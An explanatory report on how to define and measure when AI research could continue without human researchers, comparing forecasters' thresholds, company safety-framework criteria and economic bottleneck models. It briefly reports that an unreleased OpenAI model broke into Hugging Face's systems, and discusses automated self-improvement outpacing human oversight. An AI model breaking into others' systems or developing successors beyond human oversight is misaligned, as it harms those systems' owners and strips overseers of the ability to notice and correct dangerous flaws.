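# When AI research can proceed without human researchers: thresholds and what drives them

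## What AI research consists of and how AI is used in it

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, from choosing an idea to training and testing the resulting model. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) uses the term broadly to include collecting data, designing better chips and building tools for models to use. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Much of the work now concerns large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions and write prose and computer code. The companies that build the most advanced models use them to help build the next ones.

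Developers train such a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns patterns in text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that earned a good score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits the second stage with teaching models to write code, solve science problems and act as helpful assistants. Researchers look for improvements to both stages and spend most of their time testing whether proposed improvements work.

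The idea that AI research could go on without human researchers is decades old. In 1964, the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". The idea is now called recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says this has not happened and may never happen.

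AI research that could proceed without human researchers would matter for two reasons. At present, a company that wants to do more research has to find more people who can do it. If AI systems could do all of it, the pace would no longer depend on the number of researchers. Anthropic expects it would depend on computing capacity and how quickly the systems found more efficient methods. People might also lose sight of how new systems are developed. Toner and colleagues point out that researchers already struggle to understand everything today's models produce, and that a heavily automated process would leave them less they could read and less time to read it. A company would then find it harder to notice a dangerous flaw in its own model, and governments and the public would have less time to react. Kaplan concludes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight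 while they are unsure how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The workshop participants disagreed widely about how likely any of this is. Some observers see the start of the intelligence explosion Good described, while others see something closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

### One improvement, from idea to training run

The term "AI research" is too broad for judging whether a machine can do the work. Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks, and in the United States they rely on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations. Its nearest entry to an AI researcher begins with analysing problems "involving computer hardware and software", which is also too general. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, lists more than sixty tasks from the work of a leading AI company,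 sorts them into six categories and rates how far current AI automates each one. OpenAI has since applied the list to its own staff, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) names the six phases as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

As an example of how the parts of AI research fit together, suppose a team suspects that a model would repair software better if it practised on more realistic bugs during reinforcement learning.

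The team has to decide whether the idea is worth pursuing. Another group wants the same chips for a different project, and somebody must choose between the two projects before either has results. The team then designs an experiment in which it will train two copies of a small model, one with the new exercises and one without. It also decides in advance which bugs to test them on, using only bugs that neither copy has seen.

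The team then builds the exercises, each with a broken program and an automatic check of whether a repair works. AI already does a great deal of this work. An employee of a leading company told the workshop they had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than one person could have made alone.

In the run phase, someone starts the training and monitors it. Epoch AI describes monitoring as catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back on course. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the company's model, Claude, access to the computing cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have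 needed two to three days.

Suppose the copy that practised on the new bugs scores higher. The team still has to analyse why, because the model may have learned to repair software or only a trick that passes the automatic check. Researchers look through examples and data to find out, and they use AI for this too. OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) describes how Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher at the company, uses its coding tool, Codex, to turn hunches about training data into interactive charts. Finally, the team communicates the result, for instance in a memo to the people planning the next large model.

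The memo informs the team's next decision. A method that helps a small model can fail on a large one. In 2026, for example, Anthropic found that a technique developed by its AI agents did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells. The team therefore repeats the test at a larger scale, and the change goes into a core training run only if the gain persists. This is the long, expensive run that produces the next model. OpenAI stresses that a failure at any step can delay the whole loop.

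The list describes how people do the work, which its makers acknowledge is a weakness. An AI system might not need the memo, or might make progress without doing anything that resembles the sixty tasks. A rising score across the list would be good evidence that AI is taking over the present job, but AI could also make the job obsolete without doing all of it.

### What people, compute and agents contribute

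This loop has three inputs, the first of which is human work. Toner and colleagues divide this work between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprising results, and research engineers, who write the code, keep experiments from crashing and fix bugs. The two roles overlap.

The second is compute, the computing capacity that a company uses to train models, run experiments and run the AI systems that assist its staff. All three uses draw on the same expensive stock of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Compute rarely sits idle, and an experiment that gets it usually displaces another. For example, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026. Over the following week, the chips assigned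 to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but work on other models offset about 85% of that drop.

Agents are the third input. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. A language model writes a command, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next command. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished. An agent can also start other agents and give them parts of the task. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. That figure counts running time, so it measures how much researchers use agents, not how much the agents achieve.

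OpenAI also sorted the text its researchers' agents produced by Epoch AI's categories. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure made up the largest part. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share. The amount of text is a poor measure of importance, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that, in practice, people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds a similar division in a much larger sample, about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent by users in many occupations. People typically made most of the decisions about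 what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

### From suggesting code to working alone

Agents of this kind are recent. In about three years, software went from offering a few lines of code to working for hours.

- 2023: Staff at AI companies begin to use chatbots. A researcher asks for a short piece of code, copies it into a text editor and runs it by hand, as Anthropic recalls of its own early days.
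- 2024: Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviews eight AI researchers and engineers. The two most optimistic expect that within five years agents will implement experiments from a plain-language description. One of the others calls a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.
- 2025: Anthropic launches its agent Claude Code in February as a research preview. Agents now edit whole files and run what they have written, so they can find and correct some of their own mistakes.
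- First half of 2026: Agents work for hours and delegate to other agents. By May, Claude is the author of more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code. At OpenAI, the median use of Codex in the research department reaches 56 times its level of November 2025 by June, according to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*. In one test in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), an AI works on a single large software task for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600.
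- Second half of 2026: OpenAI announces in September that it has an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Progress was faster than the optimists Owen interviewed expected. Less than two years after the interviews, Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. The interviewees were more accurate about which work would be automated first. All eight expected automation to centre on coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results, and Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's performance at choosing goals. The 19-day run was a benchmark programming task. Working for that long on a task someone else has chosen covers only part of the loop from decision to memo.

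### Helping a researcher and replacing one

The usual measure of what AI adds is uplift: output with AI tools divided by output without them, over the same time. For a researcher who runs experiments, the sum might look like this:

- Without AI tools, the researcher completes 4 experiments in a week.
- With AI tools, the researcher completes 8 in a week, so the uplift is 8 ÷ 4 = 2.

An uplift of 2 means that a researcher gets twice as much done with AI as without it. The number depends on what counts as output, and lines of code, completed experiments and better models can each give a different number for the same week. Uplift compares a researcher who has AI with one who does not, so it does not measure what the AI would produce without a researcher.

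This is the difference between partial and full automation, terms Owen takes from economics. Under partial automation, a technology makes workers more productive but they remain necessary; under full automation, it takes over the task. Monitoring a training run can be automated either partially or fully. Software that alerts an engineer to a fault and suggests a likely diagnosis may save hours, but the engineer is still needed. A system that finds the fault, repairs it and restarts the run on its own has replaced the engineer for that task. Toner and colleagues chose not to separate the two cleanly because real projects mix them. That is reasonable for a report on how AI affects research in general, but anyone asking whether research could continue without people has to distinguish them.

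Most of the evidence from inside AI companies in late 2026 suggests that AI is helping researchers rather than working without them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes using Epoch AI's ratings to track how much of the company's research AI performs. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that in August Claude led about 26% of the work under human supervision and did none of the measured work fully autonomously. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic between August and October and reached a similar conclusion. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that the company's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, mainly because AI was helping researchers, but that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by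 itself to the most important parts of model training. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published with most of its most informative evidence redacted at Anthropic's request.

AI can replace people on single tasks without making them dispensable. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Its members moved on to other improvements to the company's systems.

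## Choosing a definition of no longer needing people

One OpenAI team no longer holds office hours, because agents now do the troubleshooting. To say that AI research as a whole no longer needs people, we have to define which people we mean and how well the work must continue without them. Forecasters and AI companies have used more than a dozen definitions. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future of AI and writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that the choice matters most to people who expect the change soon. If someone expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the time to their median forecast, the date by which they think it is 50% likely to arrive. Three years could become six or nine, even if their view of the technology stayed the same.

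### Removing everyone

Cotra imagines that every person in a sector stops working and asks how far output would fall. In every major sector it would fall by 100%, as it always would have. This test doesn't measure how useful the machines are. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their tractors and combine harvesters and worked like medieval peasants, but they would fall by 100% if the farmers left, because the machines would stand idle. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive.

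A sector reaches what Cotra calls adequacy when it could, for the first time, keep making some progress without people, however slowly or wastefully. Cotra doubts that AI research has reached this point. If giant teams of agents replaced every researcher and engineer today, the agents would probably get "catastrophically stuck", and progress would stop within weeks. But Cotra is not certain, because agents can already run for long periods, start other agents and leave notes for one another. Tens of thousands of them might advance the field a little over several years, even while writing terrible code. Nobody is likely to test this, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

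The definition also needs to specify a period of time. Agents that finished the experiments already under way and then got stuck would make some progress in the first month and none in the sixth. Cotra evidently would not count that as adequacy. Anyone testing for adequacy would have to leave the agents alone long enough to distinguish slow research from research that is coming to a stop.

A sector reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the people would. At that point, people may still be better at many important tasks, and dismissing them would still do substantial damage. A sector reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed it up, as is already the case in chess. A human partner makes a chess computer play worse unless they accept every move it suggests, so anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would let the computer play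 alone.

Cotra previously used a single criterion for the full automation of AI research: the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the 25% figure "pretty arbitrary" and now places the criterion somewhat beyond parity.

The invented figures below show how these thresholds relate. In each row, the progress of a company that uses both people and AIs is set to 100.

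| People and AIs | People alone | AIs alone | Uplift | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 2 | None |
| 100 | 40 | 5 | 2.5 | Adequacy |
| 100 | 20 | 25 | 5 | Parity |
| 100 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 25% criterion |
| 100 | 5 | 110 | 20 | Supremacy |

A larger uplift, which is the first column divided by the second, lowers the bar for parity. People alone produce 100 divided by the uplift, and AIs reach parity once they can produce more than that by themselves. With an uplift of 2, AIs must be able to sustain more than half of the company's progress without people, but with an uplift of 5 they need only a little over a fifth. The company in the third row has reached parity but would still lose three-quarters of its progress if it dismissed everyone.

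The 25% criterion sets the threshold at 75 regardless of uplift. Once uplift exceeds 4/3, people alone produce less than 75, so any AIs that meet the criterion have already passed parity. The criterion is also much closer to what most people would mean by saying that research no longer needs people.

Cotra guesses that AI research will reach parity about two years after adequacy, and supremacy up to a year after parity. Two forecasters who agreed completely about the technology could therefore give dates up to about three years apart if they used different milestones. None of these milestones covers the people who make chips or run power stations. Cotra treats that work as a separate sector, AI production, with its own adequacy, parity and supremacy, and expects it to take longer because robots would have to learn a very wide range of physical skills.

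### Removing only the programmers

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, applies parity to coding alone. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which a company trying to build human-level AI would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

An Automated Coder would leave much of the work to people. In the example of the team training a model on realistic bugs, it could build the exercises, but the definition does not require it to decide whether they were worth the chips or to work out why the scores rose. As with parity, the threshold falls as engineers come to depend on AI, because the AI then has to achieve less alone before a company would rather lose the engineers than the AI. Unlike Cotra's version, the AI Futures Project's definition depends on what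 a company would prefer, and a company would presumably weigh the salaries it saved against the cost of the compute.

No company is going to run this experiment, so forecasters need something they can measure instead. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. That was one of several reasons his median forecast moved about a year and a half closer, although the definition of an Automated Coder had not changed. A precise threshold therefore removes only part of the disagreement, because people can still differ over what evidence would show that AI had crossed it.

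### Measuring speed instead

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assumes people keep working and defines AI capability by how much it speeds them up. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a 3x AI is as useful to an AI company as having all its employees work three times faster, and a 10x AI is as useful as a tenfold speedup. The baseline is a company with only the AI tools that were public in January 2023. The company using the AI gets a reasonable time to adapt, perhaps six months, and may spend as much on running it as on salaries.

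Greenblatt also guessed what such systems would be like to work with. A 3x AI would seem about as clever as an engineer in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires, but much faster and more knowledgeable. It would do some longer tasks alone and ask people for help. A 10x AI would seem like a median engineer at a top AI company, though still somewhat less robust than a person. Both descriptions assume that people are there to help.

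These multipliers apply to labour only, and Greenblatt's rough arithmetic turns them into much smaller gains in overall AI progress. He assumes that two-fifths of progress comes from better software and the rest from more computing hardware, which faster researchers do not affect. Tripling the speed of software researchers would add 2 to a starting rate of 1, but he takes off a quarter of that gain because the researchers would have to wait for compute. The result for a 3x AI is:

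3/5 + 2/5 × (1 + 2 × 0.75) = 1.6

With no shortage of compute the answer would be 1.8, and if the shortage removed half the gain it would be 1.4. Greenblatt's central guess for a 10x AI is 3.2. He prefers to define the levels by labour because people who agree about what an AI can do often disagree about compute, so they would also disagree about whether an AI met a definition that depended on compute.

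One reader saw a problem with the baseline. Companies use existing models to generate training data and to grade the answers of new ones, and some current training methods might not work at all without them. Losing those models could hurt a company more than having its staff work at half speed, so even a fairly old model might already count as a 2x AI. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees do or would otherwise do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. The reader then objected that this narrower definition would miss an AI that was poor at engineers' usual work but so good at mass-producing practice environments that it still set off very rapid progress.

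A speed scale also has no natural point at which people are no longer needed. Greenblatt's next level above the 10x AI is top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TEDAI, which beats the best human experts at virtually every task that people can do remotely. It must work at least twice as fast as they do and cost no more than about five times as much. Greenblatt later regretted leaving out a level for AI that can fully automate AI research, which he thinks probably comes before TEDAI.

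Greenblatt had also changed the cost condition. The original version required TEDAI to cost half as much as a person. He then realised that AI able to do nearly every job would push wages down and the price of compute up until employers had little reason to prefer one over the other, so an AI could fail the test because it was so successful. AI Futures Project uses almost the same name, TED-AI, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but sets no condition on speed or cost. Its definition would include a system that matched the experts at a hundred times their salary, which Greenblatt's would exclude.

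### Counting the tasks that AI has taken over

Epoch AI rates each of its sixty or so research tasks on a scale of automation levels from 0 to 5. Suppose the task is to build a test of whether a model can repair software:

- **0, not used:** the researcher builds the test without AI.
- **1, marginal:** the researcher occasionally looks something up with AI or has it polish the write-up, but works in the same way as before.
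- **2, assists:** AI noticeably speeds up parts of the job, such as writing individual functions. The researcher does most of the steering and reviews everything.
- **3, collaborates:** AI writes large pieces under close direction. The researcher makes the decisions and fits the pieces together.
- **4, leads:** the researcher asks for a test of software repair, and AI does most of the work from start to finish. The researcher supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.
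- **5, autonomous:** AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

People at a company can apply this scale to their current work without having to imagine dismissing anyone, which is an advantage over Cotra's thresholds, though Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective.

The average rating can mislead, however. If AI scores 5 on fifty-nine of sixty tasks and 3 on deciding which experiments get the chips, its average is 4.97. But if the research cannot go on without that decision, AI has still not reached adequacy. Epoch AI acknowledges that a useful measure would have to identify which tasks AI must automate to set off an intelligence explosion, and nobody yet knows which those are. The wording of level 5 raises a similar but smaller problem. "Little or no human involvement" covers an agent that needs ten minutes of a researcher's time each week, which would stop working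 without researchers, as well as one that needs no time and would keep going.

### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI has set two goals that sound like thresholds for replacing people. In autumn 2025 it announced that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and it says that by its own measurements it met this goal. Its goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that can "work under human supervision" to advance deep learning, the technique behind current models, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

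Both definitions keep a person in charge. The intern works "under human direction" on tasks that someone has defined, and the researcher would need supervision, though OpenAI does not say how much. The wording would fit a person who approves a research plan every month or one who corrects an agent every hour. OpenAI also distinguishes these goals from full recursive self-improvement, which it says it does not yet know how to reach safely.

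Even the claim about the intern depends on whether the system must be described as "autonomous". FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, tracks a stricter version of the milestone that requires this description. It gave this version a 43% chance of being met, largely because it was unclear whether OpenAI's announcement counted.

### The thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

The definitions with the most practical force are in companies' safety frameworks, where each company lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all include AI research among these abilities. A model can meet OpenAI's or Anthropic's most serious threshold by either speeding up research enough or replacing human researchers, while Google has a separate threshold for each.

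#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High in AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline", as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This is a test of speed-up, since every researcher keeps their job and gains an assistant. AI Lab Watch, which follows companies' safety practices, considered the threshold low enough because it did not find weaker models frightening in this respect.

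A model can reach Critical in two ways. The first is to be a superhuman research agent. This is a test of ability that comes close to replacement and sets no condition on cost. The second is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the speed test would come too late. At five times the 2024 pace, almost three years of progress would happen in seven months, before OpenAI had to act. The post adds that OpenAI never defines a "generational improvement", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 safety report that had no outside evaluators.

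The complaint about lateness is fair for the speed test. OpenAI presumably included the ability test so that something would trigger earlier, but "superhuman" is at least as hard to measure as a generation of progress. The post's remedy is to halt once an AI has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by an independent body. That would be easier to check, but it would base the threshold on task length and again give little indication of whether people were still necessary.

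OpenAI's September account of its research reports early evidence that the Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, but states no conclusion about self-improvement. The thresholds may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

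#### Google

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind, separates speed from replacement more clearly, with one threshold for acceleration and another for automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google gives no number for "substantially". A model reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that tries to make AI more capable, for roughly the same total cost.

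The automation level is therefore a test of replacement at comparable cost. Even on the natural and demanding reading of "any team" as whichever team one picks, a model could pass by replacing each team in turn, while people on all the other teams kept giving it requests and corrections, and still fail if everyone left at once. Cotra's thresholds would reveal that failure because they apply to the removal of everyone at once.

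In an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said that acceleration and automation would probably appear together, but that either alone could increase some of the risks. It recommends stricter security against theft for a model at the automation level, because a thief with enough compute and a model that could do all the research might quickly develop far more powerful systems. Google expects acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into how the company works, so a thief who took only the model would gain less.

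According to FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which summarises the model's abilities and test results, lists both levels as not reached.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets one threshold that models can cross by either replacement or speed. They cross it by replacement if they could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5". This requires replacing more people at once than Google's wording does, but it allows a higher cost. A system that cost four times as much as the staff it replaced would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

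Models cross the threshold on speed if Anthropic sees or expects AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate, and if automated research could plausibly explain much of the change. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In Anthropic's example, compute might grow threefold in a normal year and algorithms might become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

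That differs from doubling what each researcher gets done, because twice the input need not produce twice the progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April after readers noted that the previous wording could mean either.

METR's October assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which comes close to meeting this part of the threshold. The finding doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met it, because Anthropic's test covers capabilities as a whole and compares them with its fastest past progress. METR attributed the faster pace mainly to AI helping researchers, so Anthropic could plausibly cross its threshold by speed while its researchers were still essential. A headline that the company had passed its limit for "automated R&D" would then wrongly suggest that it no longer needed them.

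Anthropic says that its models have not crossed the threshold in either way. It reported that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its researchers and engineers and did not meet the acceleration test. It later rated the risk from automated research as low for Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described in its safety report as still "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

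Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a lower threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, a complete rewrite of the policy took effect. The July version has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds. The remaining test of replacement is easier to rule out for now because it covers the whole research staff, but it will also give less warning.

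### The thresholds compared

Of these definitions, only Greenblatt's levels, Google's automation level and Anthropic's test of replacement explicitly limit what the AI may cost. None of them sets a success rate. They mostly require reliability indirectly, by removing people, since an AI with nobody to correct it has to notice and fix its own mistakes.

| Threshold | People removed | What it measures | Does cost enter? | Does reliability enter? |
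|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Everyone in AI research | Whether any progress continues | No | Yes, implicitly: agents must not get permanently stuck |
| Parity | Everyone, compared with removing all the AIs | Which loss slows progress more | No | Implicitly, but the bar falls as uplift rises |
| 25% criterion | The leading company's technical staff | Whether progress slows by less than 25% | No | Yes, implicitly |
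| Supremacy | Everyone in AI research | Whether progress speeds up | Loosely: people are no longer worth their overhead | Yes, implicitly |
| Automated Coder | Software engineers, compared with removing AI from coding | Which loss the company would prefer | Indirectly, through the company's choice | Indirectly, through the company's choice |
| 3x and 10x AIs | Nobody | How much faster staff would have to work to be as useful | Yes: AI budget equal to salaries | Only as far as errors reduce usefulness |
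| TEDAI (Greenblatt) | Nobody, though people become replaceable | Performance against top experts | Yes: within a factor of 5 | Yes, implicitly |
| Automation level 5 | People working on one task | How much human involvement remains | No | Yes, implicitly |
| Research intern | Nobody | Ability to do well-defined tasks, some lasting days | No | No stated standard |
| Automated AI researcher | Nobody; people supervise | Ability to advance deep learning and alignment | No | No stated standard |
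| OpenAI, High | Nobody | Help equal to an engineer for every researcher | No | No stated standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Nobody explicitly | Superhuman research ability, or five times the 2024 pace | No | The faster pace must last several months |
| Google, acceleration | Nobody | Whether AI has substantially sped up progress | No | No |
| Google, automation | Any one team working on AI capabilities | Full automation of the team's work | Yes: roughly comparable | Yes, implicitly |
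| Anthropic, replacement | All research scientists and engineers | Full substitution for their work | Yes: within a factor of 5 | Yes, implicitly |
| Anthropic, speed | Nobody | Double the rate of progress, plausibly due to automation | No | No |

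## Why a large speed-up can leave people indispensable

To compare what a company would lose without its AIs with what it would lose without its people, let P be what the people produce alone, A what the AIs produce alone, and B what they produce together. Then:

- Uplift = B ÷ P
- Loss from removing the AIs = 1 − P ÷ B, which equals 1 − 1 ÷ uplift
- Loss from removing the people = 1 − A ÷ B

An uplift of 10 means that the company would lose 90% of its output without AI. Uplift does not measure how much the AIs would produce without people, so the loss from removing the people could be anywhere from nothing to 100%, depending on how well the AIs would do the work that people still do.

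### The last tenth of the work

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program will run if only part of it speeds up. The same formula applies to a research project:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time spent on tasks AI speeds up, s is how many times faster those tasks become, and S is the speed-up of the whole project. The tasks that AI doesn't speed up still take 1 − f of the original time, while the time for the rest falls from f to f/s.

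Suppose a project takes people 100 days. AI then does 90 days' worth of the work in negligible time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project now takes 10 days, so the uplift is 10. In the formula, f is 0.9 and s is so large that f/s is close to zero, so S = 1/0.1 = 10. If AI did the same 90 days' worth of work 100 times faster than people, S would be 9.2, and no value of s could raise S above 10.

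Now suppose the people leave and AI has to do the last part too. Let v be its speed at that part relative to theirs. The part took them 10 days, so it takes AI 10/v days, and the company loses a fraction 1 − v of its output.

| AI's speed at the last part (v) | Days with people and AI | Days with AI alone | Output lost without people | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Never finishes | 100% | None |
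| 5% of human speed | 10 | 200 | 95% | Adequacy |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 90% | Parity |
| 80% | 10 | 12.5 | 20% | 25% criterion |

Parity falls at 10% of human speed because AI alone then takes 100 days, as long as people alone. But the uplift is 10 in every row, so an uplift figure, such as those some forecasters attach to the Automated Coder, cannot by itself be used to tell when people become unnecessary.

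The speed in this example also has to reflect quality. If the last part consists of choosing experiments, and AI needs twenty attempts to find one as good as a researcher's first choice, it works at roughly 5% of human speed. For some tasks, more attempts may not help at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to economic models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If no number of attempts lets AI match a researcher on the last part, v is zero and the research stops without people, however large the uplift.

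Even a higher uplift doesn't show that AI could finish the project without people. If AI did 99 of the 100 days' work and only a person could do the last day's, the uplift would be 100, but the project would never finish without a person.

The share f measures time, not lines of code. Suppose coding used to take half of an Anthropic researcher's time, and Claude, which now writes most of the company's code, does 80% of that coding instantly. Then f is 0.4, and the speed-up is 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

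### When tasks depend on one another

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same tasks in the same proportions, but researchers can change the mix. If experiments took almost no time or money to run, a team could run ten where it used to run one and spend less time choosing between them. Economists allow for this with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) uses one to study research in any field. In its model, the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

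Jones measures the strength of these bottlenecks with a parameter, θ, which sets how to average the output r of all the tasks:

Rate of progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The lower θ is, the more the weakest tasks count. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI raises the output of one of them without limit:

- **θ = 1, the ordinary average:** progress rises without limit.
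- **θ = 0, the geometric mean:** progress still rises without limit, but more slowly.
- **θ = −1, the harmonic mean:** progress can at most double.
- **θ = −∞, the minimum:** progress does not change.

Amdahl's law is a harmonic mean of speeds, which corresponds to θ = −1. Jones thinks that θ is also about −1 in a typical research field, because an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields found this value for the median one. That study compared teams of people with different members, so it is only indirect evidence about people working with machines. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Our understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate, so other steps must be holding it back.

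Jones calculates how fast progress would be if machines became infinitely good at everything they do, assuming that θ is −1 and that machines account for a third of research spending at the start. If they took over no new tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, it would be 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90%, 225 times as fast.

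The last figure is far above Amdahl's 10 because Jones lets the team reorganise. Researchers who used to cover all the human tasks now concentrate on the remaining tenth, which raises output there tenfold. The team can also use far more of the newly automated work per hour of human work, which adds another factor of ten. The remaining factor of 2.25 comes from improving the tasks that machines already did.

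Tadepalli gives a general formula for the most that people can produce with unlimited help from AI:

Ceiling = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is what the people produce alone, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is 10 times L when σ is 0, meaning no task can make up for another. It rises to 100 times L when σ is 0.5 (equivalent to Jones's θ of −1) and to about 370 times L when σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. The possible uplift is therefore very sensitive to σ, which is uncertain.

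The size of the uplift makes no difference to whether the company needs people. In both models, zero output at any task means zero output overall. If AI cannot do the last tenth of the tasks at all, removing the people stops all output, whether the uplift was 10 or 370.

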